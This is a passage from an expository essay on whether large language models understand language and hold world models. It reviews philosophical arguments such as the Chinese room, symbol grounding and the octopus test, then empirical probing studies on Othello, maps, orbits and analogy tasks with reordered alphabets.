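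### What "understand" can mean

Someone who reads "Ana left the ice cream on the dashboard and went for a swim" knows without being told that the ice cream probably melted.

The word "understanding" can refer to the experience of grasping meaning. For an English speaker, reading this sentence feels different from looking at unfamiliar script. We can't observe this experience in other people, but we believe them when they report it, partly because their brains resemble our own. A language model's report would be much weaker evidence, because the model has learned from human writing how people describe their experiences and could produce the same words without having the experience.

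"Understand" can also mean having the right internal representations. The system would need internal states that represent the ice cream, its place in the car and the heat, and it would have to use those states to reach its answer. To test this, researchers could look for the state that represents the car's temperature, change it from hot to freezing, and see whether the model now answers that the ice cream stayed solid. They have run similar experiments with board games and simple programs.

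In everyday use, to "understand" something often means only to respond correctly across new situations. A person who understands the sentence about Ana can say what would have happened if she had left a candle or a tin of soup, or if it had been January in Norway. A single right answer proves little, since the model may have read a similar story, but right answers to many odd variations are better evidence.

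*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a framework by Huili Chen and colleagues that makes a similar distinction. On an "ability-based" account, a machine understands if it behaves well and succeeds on tests. The same machine can lack understanding on a "model-based" account if its internal representations are poor.

Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute set a demanding standard for understanding in their 2023 survey of the debate. As Keller and Eisenmann summarise it, understanding is causal knowledge of concepts and the relations between them, where concepts are mental models of external things and of oneself. Mitchell and Krakauer cited a 2022 poll in which language-processing researchers split almost evenly, with 51% agreeing that a model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language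 in some non-trivial sense. They also raised the possibility that LLMs have a kind of understanding unlike ours and suited to different problems.

### The Chinese room

The best-known argument against machine understanding is decades older than LLMs. Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) responded to a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. If a story says that a man in a restaurant got a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, people will say that he didn't eat it. Schank's program could draw similar conclusions from stored information about restaurants. Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, denied that the program literally understood the story.

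He imagined himself locked in a room with no knowledge of Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols in one batch with those in another by their shapes. By following the rules, he works out which symbols to pass back. Unknown to him, the batches are background information, a story and some questions, and the symbols he returns are answers. In time, nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he still understands no Chinese. The argument has four steps:

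1. A computer program works on symbols by their shape alone.
2. A person could carry out any such program for Chinese and understand no Chinese.
3. A computer running the program has nothing relevant that the person lacks.
4. Running a program is therefore never enough for understanding.

Searle regarded the brain as a machine that thinks, and he held that an artificial machine with the same causal powers would think too. He considered it an empirical question whether a different material could have those powers, like whether photosynthesis could work with a chemistry different from chlorophyll's.

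Schank's team wrote its program's rules by hand, which nobody does for an LLM. In *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, a conversation with Mounk, the writer Robert Wright says that the school that wanted to build AI from formal rules for symbols has lost, and he thinks the systems that won perform the core functions of the human mind. But Searle meant his argument to cover every program, and a person could also carry out an LLM's multiplications and additions by rule. Searle even applied the argument to a program that simulates every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. He replaced the computer with a man who opens and shuts valves in a network of water pipes, and held that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

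A common objection, which Searle calls the systems reply, is that the man is only part of a larger system that includes the rulebook and scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer assumes that if the man doesn't understand, no process he carries out can understand either. But a man who memorised a chess program could win games without knowing why any of his moves were good, so a process in his head can have an ability that he lacks in the ordinary sense. Searle would reply that winning at chess isn't understanding. A memorised rulebook the size of a large language model is also very hard to imagine, so our intuitions about it may not be reliable. A network with 100 billion weights needs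 roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each token, and a man doing one every second would take more than 6,000 years to produce a single token.

Searle's evidence is what the man in the room would say about himself, so the argument is most persuasive if understanding means an experience. It is less persuasive about internal representations, because the man has no special knowledge of what the rules represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* identifies the argument's wider target as functionalism, the view that mental states depend on what a system's parts do, not on whether they are neurons or transistors. A functionalist can agree that the man has no experience of understanding Chinese and still hold that the system understands it.

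### The symbol grounding problem

Searle also considered the robot reply, which holds that a computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs would understand because its symbols would be connected to things in the world. He answered that the man in the room would just receive more symbols. Some would come from the camera, and some that he sent out would move the robot's legs, but he would have no way of knowing that. Searle added that anyone who gives this reply concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding.

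The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad accepted that concession and asked what kind of connection a system would need. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he compares a pure symbol system to a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads only to other entries, never to an actual horse or river. Someone who already spoke English might decipher the dictionary, as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts, but only because their English is already connected to the world.

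Harnad's solution requires only some words to be connected directly to sensory experience. A system first learns through its senses to recognise categories, such as horses and stripes, and attaches a name to each. It can then learn other words from descriptions. If it reads that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it can recognise a zebra the first time it sees one. Harnad thought neural networks were a natural candidate for learning the basic categories, so his argument challenges text-only systems much more than neural networks in general.

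### The octopus and the parrot

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a language model trained only on form can't learn meaning. They use "form" for the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and "meaning" for the relation between a form and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which is usually about something outside language. Understanding an expression, on their account, is recovering that intention. Their reason is that a model given only forms has just one side of the relation, so it can't learn how the two sides are connected.

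They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

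The octopus can keep up small talk for a long time. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how B's version turned out. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it can offer only vague praise. Later a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks what to do. The octopus can't work out useful advice because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

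Bender and Koller make the same point with software. Suppose a network trains on a huge collection of Java programs without receiving their inputs or outputs. They say it would be unfair to expect the network to run a program, since nothing in its training shows what the code does.

Bender's 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper, written with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell, takes the same view of meaning. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper describes a language model as a system that stitches together forms from its training data based on how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". It argues that when the resulting text seems coherent, this is because readers are used to interpreting text as the work of someone with something to communicate.

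People tend to see minds behind fluent language, even where there are none. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) propose calling this "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They connect it with the ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot whose users credited it with understanding on the basis of superficial cues. This tendency is a good reason not to treat fluency as proof of understanding, but it doesn't show that any particular system lacks a mind. Freire and colleagues themselves say that such attributions are not necessarily mistaken.

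### Can text supply meaning after all?

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defend the theory that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts, and reject the idea that each word must be linked to a thing. A person can know what a unicorn is even though none exist, and knowing what "debt" means is mostly knowing how it relates to lending, owing and paying. They argue that an LLM has captured an important part of meaning if its internal states relate to one another in ways similar to how concepts do, which can be found out only by examining those states.

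Critics can answer that a network of relations may fit more than one world. A learner with nothing but text could learn that left is the opposite of right, that the human heart sits slightly to the left and that British drivers keep to the left. It still couldn't tell which side is which, because all those statements would be equally true in a mirror image of our world if the two words also swapped meanings. The objection is sound, but the gap it identifies may be small. A few labelled pictures would settle which side is left, which fits Harnad's proposal that a system can learn most words by description once some words are grounded.

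Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen offer a different reply in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* They conclude that the history of an LLM's training text may be enough for the model's words to refer to things. They draw on a philosophical tradition that holds that a word's reference depends on its history as well as on what is in the speaker's head. The philosopher Saul Kripke used the example of Giuseppe Peano, whom many people know only as the discoverer of certain axioms of arithmetic that Richard Dedekind apparently found first. These people still refer to Peano when they use his name, because they learned it from others in a chain that leads back to him. An LLM's training text has a history of the same kind.

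It is harder to say whether a model belongs to the community whose words it uses. On Kripke's account, a speaker who picks up a name must intend it to refer to the same person that earlier speakers used it for, and it is unclear whether an LLM intends anything. Referring to something also doesn't require knowing much about it. Hilary Putnam, another philosopher in this tradition, admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, though his word "elm" still referred to elms. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model's words could refer to the world even if the model understood very little about it.

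Many current models don't learn from text alone. Keller and Eisenmann note that many of the most powerful ones also handle images, audio or video by turning them into tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* uses "LLM" for systems that process images and tool commands as well as language. An agent that issues a command and receives the result also has some evidence of what its words do.

Critics disagree about whether training on other kinds of data, such as images, would give a model understanding. For Searle, the extra tokens are only more symbols for the man in the room, so nothing changes. In Harnad's theory, the answer depends on whether the model has learned to pick out things from sensory input and connect them with its words. Bender and Koller restricted their claim to training on form alone and allowed that other kinds of data could let a system learn some meaning, so their octopus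 argument doesn't strictly cover a model trained on captioned pictures. Researchers have to measure how much such training contributes compared with the far larger quantity of text.

### Does it follow that a model can't do the work?

Johnson states a common form of the stochastic parrot objection, that LLMs only recombine patterns without genuine understanding "and therefore must fail on truly new problems". Whether the failure follows depends on what "understanding" means. If it means an experience, we can't predict anything about a model's answers from its absence. If it means good internal representations, a model without them should go wrong in unusual cases, where memorised patterns don't help. If it means performing well across new situations, then failing on new problems is the same thing as lacking understanding, so the lack can't explain the failure.

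The Chinese room argument doesn't support the inference that systems without understanding are a dead end for AGI. Searle assumes that the answers from the man in the room are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also grants that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide range of situations, we would find it irresistible to credit it with a mind until we learned that it was running a program. He objects to "strong AI", the claim that the right program literally has a mind. He doesn't object to "weak AI", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes as the view that computers only simulate thought. An AGI in the sense of OpenAI's charter, which requires only economically valuable work, could be weak AI, so someone could accept Searle's argument and still expect machines to take over most jobs.

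The octopus is different because A eventually realizes it is an impostor or gets no help from it. Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and its continuations were mostly grammatical but useless to anyone facing a bear. Current chatbots respond with sensible safety advice. This is weak evidence of understanding, because the web has many pages about bears, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from. Advice on an improvised coconut catapult is a better test because there is less to copy, and current models can discuss such a design in detail, including which part is likely to break.

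Defenders of the octopus argument can reply that today's models are trained on more than form. Post-training adds human ratings and checks on whether code runs correctly, and those checks supply the kind of information missing from the Java example. But to protect the argument from counterexamples this way, defenders must concede that it no longer describes the models people use.

Psychologists' tests of false belief are a fairer test of understanding. In one, someone finds a bag full of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the subject has to say what this person thinks is inside. As Keller and Eisenmann recount, Tomer Ullman changed the story in 2023 by making the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn and would not believe it was chocolate. GPT-3.5 often passed the original version and failed the altered one, and Ullman concluded that LLMs probably have no theory of mind, the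 ability to keep track of what others believe.

A study by Pi and colleagues (2025), which Keller and Eisenmann also describe, found that many of the errors came from a failure to infer that someone can see into a transparent bag. These errors often disappeared when the researchers spelled this out, so the models could represent the person's belief once they had the physical fact. One would expect this sort of gap in a learner that has read about transparent bags but never looked through one. The gap also seems narrow, since a sentence of text was often enough to fill it.

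Ullman tested a model from 2022, and other studies of that generation gave mixed results. In one, Michal Kosinski had a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write 40 new false-belief tasks, so that GPT-4 could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. In another, also on newly written tasks, it scored about ten percentage points below people. These experiments are too old to show what current models can do, but they are the right kind of evidence, because someone who doubts that a model understands can predict which changes to a task will make it fail.

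Keller and Eisenmann object to the way critics interpret such failures. They argue that understanding is not all or nothing, because people differ in these abilities and children acquire them gradually. One clear difference between a model and a person therefore doesn't prove that the model understands nothing. Searle had already responded to this kind of argument in 1980. He accepted that understanding comes in degrees, and said that he understood English well, French less well and German still less, but he insisted that a computer's understanding was zero. His position is consistent if understanding requires a kind of experience that computers entirely lack, but it is hard to defend if understanding means responding correctly, since a model that solves half of the altered tasks has done better than one that solves none.

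### Where researchers stand now

In September 2026 Sara Talpos interviewed five experts for the magazine *Undark* on whether AI can ever match human intelligence. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on learning technology, reports in *What Does the ‘I’ in AI Really Mean?* that most of them regard machine and human intelligence as fundamentally different. Bender, one of the five, says that people attach meaning to words and machines don't. Downes thinks the two kinds of intelligence are basically the same. He complains that the interviews don't explain what makes them different, and suspects that nobody knows how people attach meaning to words. His complaint also applies to Searle, who says the brain has special causal powers but can't say which of its properties produce them. Without such an account, there is no way to check whether a machine has what people have, but the lack of one doesn't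 support Downes's view either.

Melanie Mitchell, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), argues that AI doesn't "think" or "reason" as people do, and discusses how to better measure what it does. Her position allows that machines could be capable, which Bender's often doesn't. Mitchell has also warned, in an article that Keller and Eisenmann cite, that speaking of LLMs as minds influences how people use them and which laws we make for them.

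Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, is the most prominent researcher to say outright that the models understand. On the American television programme *60 Minutes* in 2023, he argued, much as Sutskever did, that a model has to understand sentences to predict the next word well. He had given GPT-4 a puzzle about a house with white, blue and yellow rooms, in which yellow paint fades to white within a year and the owner wants every room white in two years' time. GPT-4 advised repainting the blue rooms and leaving the yellow ones to fade. Reaching this answer requires combining the fading with the deadline, so it is some evidence of understanding in the sense of good performance. One puzzle isn't enough to establish how far the ability extends, and it provides no evidence either way about whether the model has experiences.

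Hinton has since argued that machines can have experience too. He imagines a chatbot with a camera and a robot arm. It points at an object correctly until someone puts a prism in front of the lens, which makes it point to one side. After learning about the prism, the chatbot says it had the subjective experience that the object was off to one side. Hinton thinks it would be using those words exactly as we do, because he takes a report of subjective experience to describe how the world would have to be for the speaker's senses to be working properly. On that theory, Searle's man lacks nothing when he works with symbols from a camera. But the chatbot's remark is evidence of experience only for someone who already accepts Hinton's theory of what such remarks mean, and a follower of Searle would say that the man in the room could produce the same remark in Chinese.

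## Do language models hold a model of the world or a collection of shortcuts?

Experiments have found both world models and collections of shortcuts in neural networks. A world model is an internal representation of how some domain works that the network can use to predict what would follow from a change. (LeCun also uses the term for a separate kind of system that he wants to build.) Shortcuts are rules that give the right answer in familiar cases and fail elsewhere. Researchers can look for a world model by recording the numbers inside a network while it works, so they don't have to rely on what a chatbot writes about itself.

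### Probes and interventions

Each layer of a network represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to read some fact from those numbers. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used probes on a network they had trained on Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the opposing discs they trap. The network received only lists of moves from 20 million random legal games, without the rules or a picture of the board. In new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When the researchers excluded every game with a particular first move from training, about a quarter of all possible games, the error rate was still 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

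They then trained a probe to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. At the best layer, it misclassified about 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26% of squares on a network with random weights, and always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time.

A probe that works proves little by itself. Even a network with random weights preserves some information about the moves, so the probe can do part of the calculation that researchers credit to the network. A network may also contain a fact without using it to produce its output.

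To test whether the network uses the board state that the probe reads, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe read one square differently, say black instead of white, and then let the network finish its calculation. If the network relied on this internal board, its predicted moves should fit the altered position. Over 1,000 test positions, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had not changed. The method worked just as well on 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. Those positions can't appear in any memorized legal game, so this is good evidence that the network computes its moves from a representation of the board.

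A probe that fails doesn't prove much either. Li and colleagues' simplest probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, never got below 20% error. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that such probes do work on the same network if they are trained to detect "my disc" and "my opponent's disc" instead of black and white.

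### A map inside a language model

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether Llama-2, a family of text-trained LLMs from Meta, represents where real places are. They ran 39,585 place names through the models and trained simple probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. They measured success with R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for (1 is perfect). Probes on the largest model, with 70 billion weights, scored 0.91 for places worldwide, 0.86 for places in the United States and only 0.36 for places in New York City. Another probe predicted when historical figures had died, with an R² of 0.84.

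The probe might score well even if the model has no map. If the model represents only which country a place is in, the probe could learn the coordinates of each country's centre and supply the geography itself. To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when they trained the probe, then tested it on places in that country. On average, 16% of other places lay closer to the correct location than the probe's guess did, compared with 7% when the training data included that country and 50% for random guessing. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. They call this weak evidence that the model itself represents space.

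Gurnee and Tegmark also found individual neurons that track location or date, and used basic interventions to check that the model uses them. But a table of coordinates isn't enough to predict what would happen if something changed, and they describe it only as an ingredient of a world model. The result shows that text carries a lot of information about how the world is laid out, which is evidence against the view that a text-only model learns only which words go together.

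### Plans and concepts in production models

In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, completes a rhyming couplet. When the first line ended in "grab it", they found activity representing "rabbit" before the model had written any of the second line, which then ended in that word. When they suppressed this activity, the model ended the line with "habit". When they inserted activity for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green". Although the model was producing one token at a time, it had represented a word several tokens ahead and was building the line towards it.

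A year later, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a more general form of organisation using a tool called the Jacobian lens. According to Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, the lens measures an activation's average effect on the model's later outputs across many contexts, and so identifies concepts that the model is ready to put into words. These concepts appear in a band of middle layers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares them to the small part of brain activity that a person can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning, while the rest runs automatically.

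The comparison comes from a theory of consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists behind the theory, commented on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They had first discussed it with the team over several rounds, and the team revised its report partly in response to their questions. The finding matters for world models because a shortcut tied to one phrase or task would not produce concepts that a model can use for many purposes. But a model could use a concept flexibly and still be wrong about how the thing it represents behaves, so researchers also need to test whether the model's representations are consistent with one another.

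### Good directions from a bad map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, ran such a test with taxi journeys in Manhattan. They represented the streets as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links, and trained networks on sequences of directions such as "north, east, east". They trained one network, with 89 million weights, on 2.9 million shortest routes. Given a new start and destination, it almost always found a valid route, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. A probe identified the taxi's current intersection from the network's activations 91% of the time.

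None of this required a coherent map, as Vafa and colleagues illustrate with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns are so rarely full. To detect success achieved without a map, the researchers compared pairs of partial routes that lead to the same corner and have the same destination. The same onward journeys are possible from both, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for each. A true map scores 1 on this test, and the network scored 0.10.

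Vafa and colleagues also trained a larger network, with 1.5 billion weights, on 91 million random walks through the city. It scored higher on the same test, at 0.50, but the street map they reconstructed from its routes contained streets with impossible orientations and others that would have to pass over neighbouring streets. They got a much more accurate map from real routes with random errors added at the network's error rate, so random errors alone don't explain the flaws in the network's map.

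The researchers then forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with another valid one. A route to the destination always remained.

| Chance of a forced turn at each step | Valid routes, trained on shortest paths | Valid routes, trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The network trained on random walks had more weights and more data, but these don't seem to explain why it was less fragile. Another network with 1.5 billion weights, trained on 31 million slightly varied shortest routes, was just as fragile as the small one. Random walks include turns that no sensible driver would make, so they show what lies beyond the usual routes. Similarly, in Othello, a network trained on random games did well on the tests of coherence, while one trained on championship games did badly.

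*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* reports substantial gains on the taxi task from adding layers and almost none from making them wider. This fits the limits on a single pass described earlier, because tracking a taxi means updating its position after every turn.

Vafa and colleagues found the same sort of inconsistency in LLMs on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the full seating plan. But when two sets of clues allowed exactly the same arrangements, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, scoring only 0.21 where a consistent solver would score 1. The result is dated, since GPT-4 is a 2023 model, but it shows that an LLM too can give good answers without a coherent model of the problem.

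### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler worked out in the early 1600s that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that can predict orbits has also learned Newton's law.

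Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, with up to ten planets each, and turned the planets' positions into 20 billion tokens. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next position with an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousand times smaller than the error from assuming the planet hadn't moved.

To find out what the network had learned, the researchers used what they call an inductive bias probe. Any small set of examples fits many rules, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some of them over others. If a network has learned Newtonian mechanics, then a few examples of some new quantity should lead it to a rule based on masses, positions and velocities. The test has four steps:

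1. Choose a candidate world model, which assigns a "state" to every input. For a planet, the state consists of the masses and the relative position and velocity.
2. Invent many small datasets whose answers depend only on the state. For the planets, the researchers made 100 datasets of 100 examples each.
3. Train a fresh copy of the network on each dataset.
4. Compare the copies' predictions on new inputs.

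If the answers are just 0 or 1, this gives two measures:

Respecting state = P(same prediction, given the same state)

Distinguishing state = P(different predictions, given different states)

Both tests are necessary, since a network that always answered 1 would do perfectly on the first and fail the second. A planet's state varies continuously, so for orbits the researchers measured how closely the network's predictions for one orbit tracked those for another. They compared the pattern with that of an "oracle", a simple program given the true state. The network did badly, often making similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

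They also trained the network to predict gravitational force. Newton's law gives the force between a star and a planet with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The network's predicted forces were poor, even for our own solar system. The researchers then ran symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on predictions from five random samples of solar systems. It returned a different formula each time, including these two:

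F ∝ (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/r + m₂)

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

Three of the five formulas did not include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times from the oracle's predictions, so the method could find the law when the predictions followed it.

The formulas are better read as a sign that the network's predictions did not follow Newton's law than as evidence that it contains five strange laws of gravity. A search for a formula returns one even when the predictions follow no simple rule, and the result then depends on the sample.

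A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star, so the network could hardly infer it from the positions, which might also make the test seem unfair. To allow for this, Vafa and colleagues included two true force values from every test orbit in the training examples. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and still didn't get Newton's law.

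In Othello, the researchers took networks that predicted legal moves and trained them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained errors but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. This suggests that a network can keep only as much of the board as its task requires. What it keeps can still help with other tasks. A transformer first trained to predict moves correctly identified which colour had more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch.

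Vafa and colleagues also tried a small version of the force test on three LLMs: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's 450 positions and ten force values, labelled only "outcomes", and had to predict the remaining values. Most of the results were poor. All three models could have stated Newton's law if asked, so the difficulty was recognising that it applied. But the test covered only five solar systems and used models from 2025, so it's weak evidence about current ones.

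### Why the orbit network missed Newton's law

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token. The network started with no information about which bins were next to each other and had to learn this from data. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly learned it. The best simple probe recovered positions from its tokens with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clumps. Without accurate distances, a network can't work out a force that depends on distance.

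Using the coordinates directly as numbers avoids this problem, but small errors built up as the network fed its predictions back in, until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. It then predicted orbits better than the version that used tokens, but it still did not learn Newton's law.

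The last change was to limit how far back the network could look. In Newtonian mechanics, two recent positions are enough to work out the next one:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The planet's acceleration depends only on its current position. When the network was given only two positions, probes recovered the gravitational force from its activations with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 positions, the R² for force fell to about 0.9, and probes instead recovered the dimensions of the ellipse, with an R² of 0.998. A network given most of an orbit can fit an ellipse to it and continue the curve, as Kepler would have done.

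So "shortcut" seems too harsh a word for what the long-context network learned. Ellipses describe its data correctly and compactly, and they gave more accurate long-range predictions than the force-based method. But they don't cover situations outside the data, such as a passing star pulling a planet off its ellipse.

The two-position limit also gives the network a strong hint. Liu and colleagues chose it because they knew the form of Newton's law, and a scientist studying an unknown system wouldn't know how much history to allow. Their evidence comes from simple probes on a simplified version of the task, and they acknowledge that probing requires researchers to know what to look for. They show that a transformer can represent gravitational force, but they didn't repeat the test in which a network has to apply what it has learned to a new quantity, so they haven't yet shown that it would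 use the force for anything else.

### When facts don't connect

A coherent world model should also support inferences from the facts it contains. For example, if a step left leads from square 2 to square 1, a step right from square 1 leads back to square 2. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) built artificial worlds of 1,024 states governed by rules like "right undoes left". They trained small networks on 95% of the moves and tested them on the remaining 5%, which could all be deduced from the rules and the training moves.

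Networks trained on paths with every intermediate state visible learned the given moves perfectly but got the missing ones right about as often as chance. More weights, larger worlds and longer training didn't help. In most of their errors, the network gave the result of a different action from the same state, as if left and right were the same. Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding networks had also failed when training supplied the intermediate answers. Detkov and Thomson then hid the intermediate states, so a network saw only the starting point and the actions and had to work out where they led. On the same paths, accuracy rose to an average of 96% for three types of rule. Neither method worked for rules about cycles, such as "three steps bring you back to the start".

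Detkov and Thomson found the same pattern in pretrained LLMs with up to 4 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models on family relations and other facts about renamed people. After sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", the models almost never identified Vera as Dana's grandparent. After "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", they got 73% of such questions right. Part of that gain may come from the second sentence being so close to the answer. In an artificial version of the task, accuracy fell from 92% to 50% when the researchers removed the paths that led directly to the answers.

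Longer chains of inference were harder. A network trained on two-step paths recovered 95% of the facts that followed directly from what it had seen, 49% of those that required inferring another missing fact first, and 15% of those that required one more stage of inference. Training on four-step paths raised the second figure from 49% to about 95%.

These tests concern facts stored in a model's weights. If both sentences about Dana are in the prompt, an LLM can work out the answer in a chain of thought, which is much easier. The weakness matters most when a model has learned two facts at different times and nothing in the prompt connects them.

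### From small networks to frontier models

The small experiments are enough to refute two general claims. The Othello network shows that next-token prediction can produce an internal model that controls a network's output, so critics can't rule out such a model from the training objective alone. The taxi network shows that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a coherent model, which weakens Sutskever's argument that good prediction amounts to understanding, at least for predictions close to the training data.

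The taxi and orbit results are a poor basis for estimating how coherent a frontier model is. The taxi network was trained only on directions and the orbit network only on positions, so each could succeed with a description that worked only for that kind of data. An LLM trains on maps described in words, complaints about one-way streets, physics textbooks and worked problems about satellites. Success across all of these probably favours a shared representation, for the same reason that random walks produced a better map than shortest routes. Frontier models also have far more weights, get further training and can write out their reasoning. But no amount of text covers every case, and where the text includes only the usual cases, an LLM could have the same weakness as the taxi network. Frontier models probably have fairly coherent models of some domains and patchy ones of others, and a high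 score on familiar questions isn't enough to tell which domains are which.

People also rely on incomplete models of the world. In 1978 the psychologists Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe found that people tend to place Reno, Nevada, east of San Diego, California, although it is further west. People seem to reason from the positions of the states, since most of Nevada is east of California. Gurnee and Tegmark worried that their probe might be using the same shortcut. Kepler's followers predicted orbits for decades without a law of gravity, so failing to discover one from a table of positions hardly distinguishes machines from people.

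An incomplete map therefore doesn't show that a system lacks understanding. How the system copes when its map is wrong is better evidence. A driver forced off a familiar route can read the street signs, notice a mistake and turn around. The taxi network trained on shortest paths completed only 8% of its journeys when one turn in ten was chosen for it, even though a valid route always remained.

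## Do language models reason or repeat patterns from their training data?

The taxi network failed when researchers forced it off its usual routes. Researchers test LLMs similarly, by changing the surface details of a familiar kind of problem while keeping its logic. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) explains that a model with a general procedure should do about as well on the altered problems as on the originals, while a model whose procedure only fits the usual conditions should do worse. GPT-4 and the three other models in that study did worse on the altered problems but still beat chance on most tasks, so they seemed to have some of both kinds of procedure.

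A drop in accuracy is evidence of recitation only if the altered problem is no harder than the original. A good score is evidence of reasoning only if the altered problem was not in the training data. Most arguments about these tests concern one of those two conditions.

### An alphabet with two letters swapped

In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat college students on several kinds of analogy. In one kind, the solver sees the letters a b c d change to a b c e and has to change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moves forward by one. Damian Hodel and Jevin West suspected that GPT-3 was drawing on similar puzzles in its training data, so in *Response* (2023) they tried the same puzzles with a shuffled alphabet.

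Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version with 28 reordered alphabets and several made of symbols. One of their alphabets swaps b and u, so it starts a u c d e and ends r s t b v w x y z. Suppose a u c d changes to a u c e, and the solver must change q r s t in the same way. The change replaces the last letter with the next one in this alphabet, and b follows t, so the answer is q r s b. A solver who mistakenly used the ordinary alphabet would write q r s u.

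On simple problems like this one, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabet became stranger. On the hardest problems, which added three complications such as doubled letters or reversed order, people got 26% right and GPT-4 20%, and the choice of alphabet made little difference to either.

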